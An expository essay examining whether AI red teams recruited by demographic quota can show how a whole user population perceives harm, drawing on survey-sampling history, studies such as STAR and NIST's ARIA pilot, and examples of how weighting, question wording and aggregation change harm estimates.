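# Can red teams recruited by demographic quota show how a whole user population perceives harm?

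## Red teams, quotas and the argument from testers to users

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own people played the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term from the military to cybersecurity, where red teams break into an organisation's computers before criminals do, and then to artificial intelligence. In AI it mostly means getting a model to produce something it should not, such as hate speech or dangerous advice. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) finds the same four steps in most exercises on generative AI: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out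 undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the model and test later ones.

People can easily agree on whether a chatbot has given away a customer's password, but they may disagree on whether a joke about people from a poor region is harmful, and the engineers who built the chatbot may not be the best judges. Gillespie and colleagues point to social media companies, which first relied on their own employees to spot harmful posts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. AI developers and public bodies now try to avoid that mistake by recruiting testers from set demographic groups, and they often ask these testers to judge the outputs as well as provoke them. Such a team can find harms that a narrower one would miss. Survey researchers have long studied the kind of sampling question this raises, which is whether the team's judgements also show how all users perceive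 harm.

### Attackers and raters

In a red team, attackers talk to the model and try to make it fail. Raters read an item, which is an output or a whole conversation, and make a harm judgement by answering a set question about whether it is harmful or how harmful it is.

The same person can attack a model and judge its replies. In an early project that Gillespie and colleagues describe, the AI company Anthropic instructed several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", and the workers then assessed the replies themselves. Other organisers give the two jobs to different people. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a challenge in late 2024 in which attackers flagged outputs they thought biased and trained annotators decided which flags to accept. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025),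 the annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flags from the in-person event and 1,887 of 3,104 from the online one, about 60 per cent both times. The attackers earned points for each success, which gave them a reason to flag generously, while the annotators followed a written guide to what counted as harmful. A person's role may therefore affect their harm judgements considerably, apart from any effect of demographics.

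### Where testers come from

Many testers are employees of the company that built the model. Some are outside experts. OpenAI consulted more than 50 before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly people who worked in cybersecurity or policed online platforms. Others are crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and are often recruited through an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up for surveys or similar tasks. Companies also hire outside vendors to do the testing. Other testers are volunteers, including over 2,000 at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. In each case, people come forward or an organiser picks them, and nobody draws names at random from a list of users.

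Teams gathered this way tend to lack demographic variety. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) notes that most red teamers in earlier studies identified as white, cisgender, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that very few red-teaming reports document demographics at all. Knowledge of the users is also limited. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, describes testers who must handle varying definitions of harm with "insufficient guidance or user research". For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that the way they think about risk leads them to overlook who the user is. Recruiting by demographic group is an obvious response to both problems.

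### Quota samples and probability samples

Suppose a chat service has 10,000 users and the company wants to know how many of them would find a particular reply harmful. These users are the target population, the people the claim is about. The company sorts them by sex and age into four groups and decides to recruit 100 raters in the same proportions. It advertises, accepts women under 35 until it has 20, turns away any more who apply, and fills the other groups the same way. Each group with a number to fill is a quota cell. The 100 raters are a quota sample, meaning that the company filled each cell to its number without selecting people at random within it.

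For a probability sample, the company would instead number the accounts, have a computer draw 100 at random, and try to recruit only those people. Every user would then have a known, non-zero chance of selection, here one in a hundred. The two samples could have the same number of people in each sex and age group, but the advertisement, the pay and people's free time determined which 20 young women took part in the quota sample.

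The figures below are invented. They compare the company's quota sample with one that has 25 raters in every cell, assuming that each cell has the same rate of "harmful" answers in both samples.

| Quota cell | Users | Raters in proportion to users | of whom say "harmful" | Raters in equal numbers | of whom say "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 35 | 2,000 | 20 | 12 | 25 | 15 |
| Women 35 and over | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 25 | 20 |
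| Men under 35 | 5,000 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Men 35 and over | 2,000 | 20 | 8 | 25 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 38 | 100 | 50 |

### Three aims that go by the name of diversity

The two samples in the table serve different aims. If a report describes its testers only as "diverse", readers can't tell which aim the organisers had.

Recruitment should be proportional if the total is meant to describe a population. A company can take the proportions from its own user records. An outside body usually cannot, and will use census shares, which describe residents rather than users. An even spread includes enough raters from small groups for their views to show in the results, and makes groups easier to compare. But its total, the 50 per cent in the table, doesn't describe any user population unless someone weights each cell by its real share.

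Another approach is to choose raters for each item from the group it attacks. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked with people who had faced the South Korean stereotype that graduates of universities outside Seoul are inferior. Their notices on two online community platforms drew 117 volunteers. The researchers asked the volunteers about past distress over the stereotype, excluded seven who showed certain symptoms of trauma, and selected 20. This is a sensible way to find people who will notice a subtle slight, but it would be a poor basis for a survey of regional graduates, because a graduate whom the stereotype had never bothered had little chance of being selected.

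### STAR, an even spread with matched raters

The best-documented example of recruitment by group is STAR, short for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming", which Google DeepMind ran on one of its own models in January 2024. The model is long out of date, but the design is still useful to study because Weidinger and colleagues explain whom they recruited and why.

A program wrote the instructions for each attack by filling in a template with up to five settings: the rule to get the chatbot to break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate, a topic and, for rules about hate speech or stereotypes, a group to target by gender, race or both. Conversations averaged about 16 turns. Two raters read each conversation, marked on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and gave written reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, an arbitrator read the conversation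 and both sets of reasons and added a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

When an attack targeted a group, the raters and the arbitrator came from that group, except in a comparison set that the researchers deliberately mismatched. By design, members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on it, and outsiders carried out the other half.

The 313 participants produced 8,360 dialogues. At least once, 225 of them attacked and 286 rated or arbitrated, so at least 198 must have done both, though never on the same dialogue. Weidinger and colleagues sought "an even spread over multiple demographic labels", including gender and ethnicity. They describe a target number of participants, which is much the same as a quota, and they missed the target for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The even spread they report is of attacks across the targeted groups.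 Of the participants, 56.2 per cent were female and 29.7 per cent male, with gender unrecorded for 10.5 per cent. One in a hundred was 65 or older, and all participants lived in the United States.

None of this counts against STAR, which did not claim to estimate what all users think. It aimed to spread attacks over the whole area of risk and to use raters who would notice what others miss. It had some success with the second aim, since raters from the attacked group reported broken rules more often than outsiders did. STAR's instructions described members of a group as the best judges of harm to it, so a rating made under them is closer to expert testimony than to an answer in a poll.

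### How recent reports speak of users and the public

Descriptions of later public exercises use looser wording. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, recommend public red teaming partly because such exercises "draw upon the diversity of an entire national jurisdiction". They write that the red teamers provide "authentic grounding in the norms, values, and discourses" of the places where people will use a system. Their first case was an online exercise in the autumn of 2024, open to any adult resident of the United States. The organisers specifically invited people such as AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and policymakers, and 457 people signed up. For an in-person event that October, they chose the team from the 30 highest scorers. An open call followed by selection for skill at breaking models does not produce a representative sample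 of a country, though the team may well be varied, and Kennedy and colleagues describe no quotas that would make it more representative.

That online exercise belonged to a pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing AI risks at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ARIA's labels blur the distinction between testers and users. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, planned questionnaires for red teamers, and for field testers who do ordinary tasks, "to gain insights into user perceptions of risk and impact exposure". In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) defines a tester as someone "also referred to as 'user'" and files the red teamers' answers under "User Perception". For an application meant to avoid television spoilers, this score was 3.34 on a ten-point scale of risk, averaged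 from a question about how many attacks had succeeded and another about how relevant the output was. The field testers, who answered a different questionnaire, produced a "User Perception" score of 5.00 for the same application. Schwartz and colleagues say that red teaming cannot give a complete picture of risk by itself, which is why ARIA also has field testers. But the heading "User Perception" does not show that some of these testers were instructed to break the application's guardrails.

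IMDA comes closest to making a claim about ordinary use, reporting that cultural bias in the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "is not uncommon in everyday use". The main evidence comes from 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, drawn from nine countries, whom IMDA and its partner institutes had identified as "representative groups of domain experts". Their instructions were to write prompts as a benign user would. The scoring system gave them three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three, so it is unsurprising that 86.1 per cent of the successes took a single prompt. IMDA says to treat the findings as "indicative signals". Its next exercise, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries and tested for data leakage, where the verdict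 depends much less on who is judging.

Neither Kennedy and colleagues nor NIST nor IMDA say outright that their testers' judgements of harm measure those of users at large. Anyone who treats the testers' figure as the users' figure has to supply the argument for doing so.

### The six premises

In the invented example, 38 of 100 quota-recruited raters called a reply harmful. The conclusion someone might want to draw is that about 38 per cent of the service's users perceive replies of this kind as harmful. Behind the figure is a sum over the four cells, each cell's share of users multiplied by the rate of "harmful" answers among its raters:

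0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38

Getting from the sum to the conclusion requires six premises. If any of them fails, the figure may still be right by luck or because two errors cancel, but the exercise no longer gives a reason to believe it.

1. The quotas describe the population the claim is about. This concerns the first number in each product. If the company had used census shares, and young men make up half of its users but a much smaller part of the country, every cell could be perfectly accurate and the total would still be wrong.

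2. Within each cell, those who take part judge as the others would. Here the second number in each product is at stake. The 20 young women who answered the advertisement stand in for 1,980 who did not, and filling the quota gives no information about whether they see harm in the same way.

3. Everyone in the population could have been recruited. STAR had no participants outside the United States, and the ARIA pilot's open call excluded anyone under 18. A chatbot may have many users of both kinds. They might happen to agree with the people who took part, but no answer collected in the exercise could reveal it if they did not.

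4. The items judged stand for what users meet. Attackers produce conversations in order to make a model fail, and none of the red-teaming datasets that Weidinger and colleagues examined fully overlapped with conversations that real users had flagged. A perfect sample of people who rate an odd sample of conversations gives a sound answer about the odd conversations.

5. The judgement given in the task is the one users would form in use. STAR's raters read a stranger's conversation with a rule from a content policy in front of them, and had to explain their answer in writing. A user meets the reply while trying to get something done, and may be hurt by it, shrug it off or fail to notice it. Whether a chatbot broke a rule is also a different question from whether its reply harmed the person reading it.

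6. There are enough people and items for the precision stated. The cell of older women in the example has ten raters, so one change of mind moves its rate by ten percentage points. Items can run short too. A hundred ratings of one reply leave open how people would take the next reply, while a design like STAR's, with thousands of dialogues and two or three ratings for most of them, can say very little about how opinion divides on any single one.

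## What a claim about users' perception of harm says, and what weaker claims need

The claim that "about 38 per cent of users perceive replies of this kind as harmful" leaves open which people count as users, which replies they judge, what question they answer, and how their answers are combined. Changing any of these can change the true figure, even without sampling error.

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, offer a template for pinning such figures down: an evaluator measures the amount of a concept in instances from a population. One of their examples is the prevalence (amount) of stereotyping (concept) in the outputs of a conversational search system (instances) in its current US deployment (population). Perceived harm needs a population of people as well as one of outputs, because the same joke can hurt one reader and amuse the next.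 Written out, the quantity is

share perceiving harm = sum over all pairs (p, i) of w(p, i) × a(p, i)

Here a(p, i) is 1 if person p would answer "harmful" about item i, and 0 if not. The weight w(p, i) is how much that pair counts, and the weights add up to 1. The wording of the question determines the answers, and the choice of people and items determines the weights. Nobody will ever collect most of these answers, so a red team has to estimate the sum from the few it has.

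### Adults, users and conversations

If 20 per cent of younger people and 40 per cent of older people judge an output harmful, the overall share who do so depends on what proportion of the people counted are young.

| Who counts (invented figures) | Younger people's share | Calculation | Judge the output harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30% | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40 | 34% |
| Users, each counted once | 60% | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 | 28% |
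| Users, counted by their conversations | 80% | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 | 24% |

A public body that speaks for residents might want the first figure. A company that wants to know how many of its customers object needs the second. The third is the chance that the person in a randomly chosen conversation would object. It would be a mistake to fill quotas from a census and report the resulting 34 per cent as the view of users. That figure is six percentage points too high, which is the error in the share of younger people (0.3) times the gap between the two groups' rates (20 points). If both groups objected at the same rate, the choice of quotas would not affect the figure.

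Real chatbot users are younger, on average, than US adults as a whole. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49 per cent use chatbots. The share was 66 per cent among people under 30, 61 per cent from 30 to 49, 42 per cent from 50 to 64, and 23 per cent from 65 up. Daily use ranged from 31 per cent of the youngest group to 7 per cent of the oldest. Adults under 30 are about three times as likely as those 65 or over to use a chatbot at all, and more than four times as likely to use one every day. As in the invented example, counting by use rather than by user gives the young even more weight.

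Education may matter more than age when matching a red team to users. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, analysed the answers of 7,209 adults to the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey. AI use rose from 42 per cent among people with no college education to 80 per cent among those with a graduate degree, and from 39 per cent in the lowest income band to 76 per cent in the highest. Multiplying these rates by the size of each group, people with at least a bachelor's degree make up 34 per cent of adults but 45 per cent of users, while people under 30 make up 19 per cent of adults and 22 per cent of users. A red team could therefore meet its quotas for age, sex and race and still have too few graduates. The survey counts people as users if anyone in their household has used an AI tool, so an older person who has never used one counts if a younger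 relative in the household has. This probably hides some of the difference by age.

Adults who don't use AI may also have their own reasons to see harm in it. Among non-users who gave a definite answer in Ford and Ford's survey, 32 per cent said they had actively opted out. A sample of users would exclude these people, who might well judge outputs more harshly than users do, although the survey did not measure this. The direction of any age effect is uncertain. In Pew Research Center's survey, the youngest adults were among the heaviest users and were also the most pessimistic, with 48 per cent expecting AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 35 per cent of people aged 65 or over. These expectations concern AI in general rather than particular replies, but they don't support the idea that people who use chatbots a lot see little wrong with them.

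User populations also change quickly. In 2023, according to Pew Research Center, 33 per cent of adults under 30 and 4 per cent of those 65 or over had used ChatGPT, or about eight to one. By 2026, when the question was slightly different, the shares were 61 and 19 per cent, or about three to one. Quotas based on the earlier survey would now produce a team that is much too young. Different chatbots also have different users. Microsoft's Copilot is most popular with people aged 30 to 49, while Character.ai, a companion service, is used by 7 per cent of people under 30 and 1 per cent of those 50 and over.

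National quotas are the wrong starting point for a service with users around the world. No sample of American adults can represent ChatGPT's users, for example. More than a billion people use it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and over half of its active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

OpenAI publishes the age mix of ChatGPT's messages, which suits a claim about conversations better than one about people. Thrive Agency, a marketing agency, reproduced the figures for March 2026, when people under 35 sent 66 per cent of messages and people aged 65 or over sent 2.4 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), these figures cover only individual accounts whose owners had stated their age, and leave out business accounts. Counting messages also gives more weight to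 people who keep using ChatGPT than to people who leave, including those who leave because a reply upset them. OpenAI found that users sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

Premise 1 therefore fails when a red team sets its quotas from a census but draws conclusions about AI users. Weighting the results to match the known make-up of AI users can sometimes correct the mistake.

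### Which outputs, and harm to whom

The set of items could be every reply the system gives in a month, every reply about health, or every reply that attackers provoked. In a hypothetical case from Chouldechova and colleagues, a red team has shown that a search chatbot can produce stereotypes, and the product team wants to know how big the problem is. The product team needs a new measurement based on responses to typical users' queries, because a sample of attacks would probably "vastly overestimate" how common stereotyping is in ordinary use.

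Raters and items must be chosen together, because different users encounter different items. A fifth of Americans under 30 told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2 per cent of those 65 or over. If a company asks a panel matched to all its users to rate replies to lonely people, older raters will strongly influence the results, even though people their age seldom have such conversations. To show how the people who receive these replies perceive them, the ratings must be weighted to match those people.

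Whether people report harm can also depend on whom the question asks about. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) point out in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* that harm can fall on the person using the system, on a third party such as the subject of a faked picture, on a community, or on society as a whole. A man who gets the cruel joke he wanted about his neighbour would say that it didn't harm him, but he might say that it could harm someone. In DIVE, a dataset of judgements on AI-generated images, raters' answers to "harmful to you" and "harmful to others" differ. Li and colleagues also cite a study of image generators in which people knew of risks to society, such as lost jobs, but were "oblivious" to risks to themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright.

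In a survey of 960 Americans, Li and colleagues found that people were widely aware of failures visible in an output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems in how developers collect and use data. A survey of perceived harm can only capture harm that people notice, so even a flawless one would not measure how much harm a system does.

Asking whether a reply breaks a policy is different from asking whether users find it harmful. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, use a distinction that Röttger and colleagues drew between descriptive labelling, in which raters are invited to give their own opinions, and prescriptive labelling, in which they are told to follow strict guidelines. Two people who disagree about whether a reply hurt them can both be right, but if they disagree about whether it broke a rule, either the rule is vague or one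 of them has misread it. A company that only wants to enforce its rule therefore needs careful readers and gains little from choosing ones who resemble its users.

The wording of a question can change the result even when the people and the items stay the same. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code that used the same description. People were less willing to say that someone had broken a rule than to say that the relevant features were there. So an organiser who asks "Does this reply break the rule on insults?" can't assume that the answers will match those to "Is this reply insulting?"

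### An average, a majority or at least once

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 users read the same five replies, and that each reply is called harmful by 20 of them. On average, 20 per cent of users call a reply harmful. If a reply counts as harmful only when a majority says so, none of the five does. The share of users who find at least one reply harmful could be anything from 20 per cent, if the same 20 object every time, to 100 per cent, if a different 20 object to each reply.

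All of these are fair summaries, and they suit different decisions. A moderator who must keep or delete a single reply may need the majority's judgement. A company worried about losing customers should care how many people it has hurt at least once, and that number grows with use. If each conversation carries an independent 1 per cent chance of harm, a person who has 100 conversations has a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful experience (1 − 0.99^100). A researcher can't estimate the share of people harmed at least once from an average over separate raters and items, and needs either many answers from each person or a record of what happened to the same people over time.

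The majority rule is a poor choice for a claim about perceptions because it discards the minority's answers. On a large service, a minority of twenty per cent is many people, and a table of majority verdicts would leave out their answers.

### One sound case proves that a failure exists

Much red teaming involves no claim about shares. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that people often use it as an "existence proof", to find examples of bad behaviour without counting them. One instance is enough to show that a behaviour exists. If a tester gets a chatbot to explain how to track a former partner's phone, then the chatbot can give that explanation, regardless of whether the tester was typical or the team met its quotas.

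For the case to be sound, someone must record the whole exchange and the system's version and settings, so that others can check that the system people use produced the output. The output must also be a real failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another team had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. They found that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of ten prompts about political activities, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be allowed for two.

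When the question is perceived harm, one sincere rater's report that a reply hurt them proves that it can hurt somebody. A varied team is a good way to find such replies, since people with different lives will try different things and be hurt by different replies. But the team's reports don't show how often users are hurt, and if nobody on the team reports harm, other users may still be hurt.

### Comparing groups and comparing models

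A red team may also report that one group judges an item more harshly than another. This comparison is often safer than a claim about the share of either group that sees harm, because errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. Suppose that, in the invented example, volunteers in both age groups are ten percentage points more likely to see harm than other people their age. The measured rates will be 30 and 50 per cent instead of 20 and 40, but the gap will still be 20 points.

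Ripberger, in *Sampling II*, lecture slides on surveys, says that samples without random selection are generally better at measuring relationships than exact levels. An online panel might overstate support for climate policy and still show correctly how that support varies with ideology. Ripberger adds that hidden biases can distort relationships too. Suppose 20 per cent of younger people and 40 per cent of older people would object. If the younger volunteers are ten points harsher than their peers and the older ones ten points milder, both groups will show 30 per cent and there will be no gap. If both groups of volunteers are ten points harsher, the figures will be 30 and 50 per cent. The difference will still be correct, but older people will appear 1.67 times as likely to object, when they are actually twice as likely.

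Errors may be larger for some age groups than for others. Pew found that 66 per cent of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20 per cent of those 65 or over. It also found that 31 per cent of the younger group were very or extremely confident in using them, compared with 6 per cent of the older group. An advertisement for chatbot testers will therefore probably attract young people who are fairly typical of their age group, but older people who are rather unusual for theirs.

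To compare groups, a study must give everyone the same question and the same role, with either the same items or random draws from the same pool. It also needs a reason to think that volunteering selected people in much the same way in each group. STAR found that raters from an attacked group reported broken rules more often than outsiders did. That difference can hold even if neither group's rate matches its rate in the population. Equal quotas also help make the comparison precise. With 100 raters and answers that vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference is two-thirds larger for a 90 to 10 split than for a 50 to 50 split.

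Comparing two models is similar. If the same testers judge both, a strict tester will be strict about both, and the effect on the comparison mostly cancels. But the testers must put the same effort into attacking each model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The first method produced 392 responses for each prompt and kept the one that looked most successful, while the second produced only one. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better. The same problem arises if a red team spends an afternoon on one model and a week on another.

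The judges' mistakes must also be alike for both models. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems fail equally often, on half of all attempts, and a judge is right about 80 per cent of the outputs of each. The expected failure rate is

measured rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless outputs wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose that two systems each produce harmful outputs half the time. For the first system, the judge catches 76 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless outputs, so the measured failure rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For the second, the judge catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless outputs, so the measured rate is 0.60. The first system therefore looks clearly safer even though the two are equally safe. This could easily happen with human raters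 if one model's polite phrasing hides its insults and the other's blunt phrasing makes harmless replies look rude.

Even with perfect judges, which of two models ranks as less harmful can depend on who the judges are. Suppose that the output in the first invented example came from model X, which 20 per cent of younger people and 40 per cent of older people judge harmful, and that the figures for model Y's output are 30 and 25 per cent. Among all adults, 34 per cent judge X's output harmful and 26.5 per cent judge Y's harmful, so Y does better. Among users, the two tie at 28 per cent. When judgements are weighted by conversations, X does better, with 24 per cent against 29 per cent for Y.

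Rankings of models by preference vary between demographic groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) presents HUMAINE, a project in which people of different backgrounds compare models in pairs. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Participants judged which model they preferred, not which was harmful, so harm rankings may shift by a different amount. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures disagreement more directly, as the probability that two groups of raters prefer opposite models in the same pair. A red team that ranks models could report the same probability for judgments of harm. If every group ranks the models in the same order, the groups' shares don't affect the overall ranking. Otherwise the team has to say which population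 the ranking is for.

### Two meanings of "representative"

The remaining claim is that the people affected by a system had a say in judging it. Organisers often call such a team "representative", a word that has caused trouble for more than a century. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces its statistical and political meanings. In statistics, a representative sample supports accurate conclusions about the whole population. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, in a 1934 paper, preferred to speak of a representative method, one that gives reliable estimates on average. Such a method can produce an accurate estimate even from a sample whose makeup differs greatly from the population's, as long as the researcher knows each person's chance of selection.

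In politics, a representative stands or speaks for other people. Some people argue that representatives should resemble those they represent, because people who share an experience are better advocates for others who have it. The political theorist Anne Phillips called this idea the "politics of presence". Others think that good judgement matters more than likeness, or that representatives should be answerable to the people they speak for.

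Chasalow and Levy use a case from American farming to show how the two meanings can diverge. In 1862 the *American Agriculturist* asked readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the new US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they were better judges than their neighbours. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, farmers began to report only on their own farms. They were now examples instead of spokesmen, so it mattered whether they were typical, and the department eventually turned to probability sampling. In a phrase that Chasalow and Levy quote, "representativity had replaced participation", because random selection ended the department's long relationships with its volunteers.

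STAR's matched raters are closer to the early crop reporters, while a survey respondent is closer to the farmer who reports only on his own land. George Gallup blurred this difference when he promoted his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s. He presented them both as science and as a way to restore the "voice of the common man", although it was businesses, the press and political parties that used the results. A developer who calls a quota-recruited red team "representative of our users" can just as easily confuse the two meanings.

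Fleisig and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that "diverse recruitment is not enough". Even an unbiased sample from a pool of paid raters represents the wider population poorly, they say, because the pool differs from the population, few people rate each item, some raters do far more than their share, and majority votes erase minority views. Quotas can change the mix of people in the team, but they don't fix the other problems. Fleisig and colleagues recommend a representative sample of potential users when the aim is to reflect those users' views.

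They also defend hearing from a range of groups, even when the groups often agree. People from different backgrounds ought to be heard, and groups that hardly differ across a whole dataset can differ greatly on a particular topic. Quotas are good at ensuring that small groups are included. If a group makes up 1 per cent of users, a simple random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of its members, and a quota of five removes that risk.

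Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, make a related point about test data. Testing a hate speech detector on a random sample of Portuguese means testing it on mostly Brazilian Portuguese, which may miss what people say in Angola or Mozambique. The word "bicha", for example, means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. To catch such differences, a tester needs someone who knows each variety of the language, almost regardless of the country's size. Giving extra weight to a few examples from a small group doesn't solve the problem, because it repeats those examples without adding different ones.

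Bergman and colleagues also question the focus on users. The user of a face recognition system is more likely to be a police officer or an engineer than a person whose picture is in the database. A chatbot that insults a minority may mostly harm people who never use it, and a perfect survey of its users could show that nearly all of them were content. An organiser may therefore have good reason to seek out the people at risk and give them more than their share of places on the red team.

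To claim that these people had a say, the organisers would have to fill the places and also show what the testers could decide, such as whether they could change the questions or the definition of harm, and what the developer did with their answers. Chasalow and Levy observe that being included in a sample gives nobody power over how others use the data. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting opinions from minorities can unduly burden them if the system does not serve them better as a result.

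## Why matching demographics is not random selection

An organiser can know exactly who a service's users are, fill every quota, and still report the wrong share of users who see harm. The weak point is premise 2, the assumption that the people who take part judge harm as others in their quota cell would. Survey statisticians argued about the same weakness a century ago, when they had to choose between picking a sample to resemble the population and drawing one at random.

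### Neyman's case for drawing at random

According to the statistician Ken Brewer, a 1925 meeting of the International Statistical Institute in Rome accepted both random selection and purposive selection, in which researchers deliberately choose the sample. Two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, then used purposive selection on their country's 1921 census. The original returns were due to be destroyed, and they wanted to keep about 15 per cent for future research. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages for seven known characteristics, or "controls", including the birth rate, matched the national averages. They didn't choose the districts at random because, by their calculation, 29 random districts were unlikely to come very close to the national average income.

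The chosen districts matched the whole country well on the averages of the seven controls, but often poorly on other characteristics. Even for the controls, the spread of values matched less well than the averages. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used this result as evidence against purposive selection.

Purposive selection relied on a straight-line relationship between each control and whatever the researcher wanted to know. Neyman plotted income against the birth rate for Italy's districts and found a line that was "far from being straight". That check requires data on the whole population, which a researcher with only a sample doesn't have. Neyman wrote that the method might still give perfect results, but that they would be due to the investigator's intuition and "good luck".

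Random samples also give wrong answers, but a statistician can calculate how often. A 95 per cent confidence interval from a random sample should miss the true figure about one time in twenty, whatever the population is like. Neyman called a method representative only if it allowed this kind of calculation.

He advised using what is already known about a population to divide it into groups, called strata, and then drawing at random within each. For a survey of Polish workers, he had the country divided into 113 strata containing 123,383 small districts, and the sample included 1,621 of them. A company could do the same with its quota cells, drawing its 20 women under 35 at random from the list of all its female users under 35.

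Not all of Neyman's argument applies to red teams. Gini and Galvani chose whole districts, some with about a million inhabitants, and Neyman compared them to a gambler who stakes £100 on a single bet. A team of 300 separate people avoids that problem, but his other objection still applies, because a match on the controls is no evidence of a match on anything else. Jerit and Barabas (2023) make the connection to modern opt-in panels, whose operators try to meet demographic quotas for each study. They consider "sampling" a misnomer for this process, which they describe as closer to "purposive selection".

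### What a random draw guarantees

W. Edwards Deming's essay *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* compares sampling to buying apples by looking at the top layer of a container. The top layer is a good guide to the rest if someone has mixed the apples well, but not if the grocer has put the best on top. A statistician who selects apples using random numbers doesn't have to trust the grocer, because the selection doesn't depend on how the apples were arranged. A buyer who uses quotas gets the right number of red and green apples but still takes them all from the top.

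Random selection works because a person's chance of being picked has nothing to do with their opinions. If 30 per cent of users would call a reply harmful, each random draw has a 30 per cent chance of picking one of them. The same holds for people with a dark sense of humour, people who have suffered abuse online and people who distrust AI. Nobody needs to measure these traits or know which of them affect harm judgements. Mercer (2017), in slides for a talk on bias in surveys, stresses that this guarantee depends only on knowing how people were selected and requires no knowledge of the population.

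The guarantee applies on average. If the true figure is 30 per cent, a random sample of 100 users would usually give a figure between 21 and 39 per cent, but sometimes the result would fall outside that range. The guarantee also requires the draw to cover the entire population and everyone drawn to respond, which hardly ever happens.

Mercer lists three conditions that must hold when selection is not random, and they correspond to the first three premises. "Exchangeability" means that participants are like non-participants who share their measured characteristics (premise 2). "Positivity" means that no distinct kind of person is missing from the sample (premise 3). "Composition" means that the sample has the right mix of people, or that the researcher can adjust it to get that mix (premise 1).

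### What a quota sample must assume

Opinion pollsters in Britain also use quotas. In *An assessment of the causes of the errors…*, which comes from an inquiry into why the polls underestimated the Conservative lead in 2015, Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues formally set out what pollsters must assume. Pollsters usually fill quotas for characteristics such as age and region, then weight the answers to match known population figures for those characteristics and often for others, such as how people voted last time. The assumptions are implicit in this arithmetic, and Sturgis and colleagues don't suggest that pollsters formally invoke them to justify their work.

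The central one is that, for any given value of the weighting variables, the people in the poll are like a random draw from the people in the population with that value. For harm judgements, it becomes

share of participants in cell x who say "harmful" = share of all users in cell x who would say "harmful"

apart from chance variation, and for every cell x. This is premise 2 in exact form.

Sturgis and colleagues give an example of how demographic matching can fail. Suppose that, among people of the same age, sex, region and past vote, those who answer polls are better educated than the rest. If better-educated people also vote differently, the poll will be wrong even though its sample matches the population on every weighting variable. A red team has the same problem if its members are better educated than other users in the same quota groups and education affects what they find harmful.

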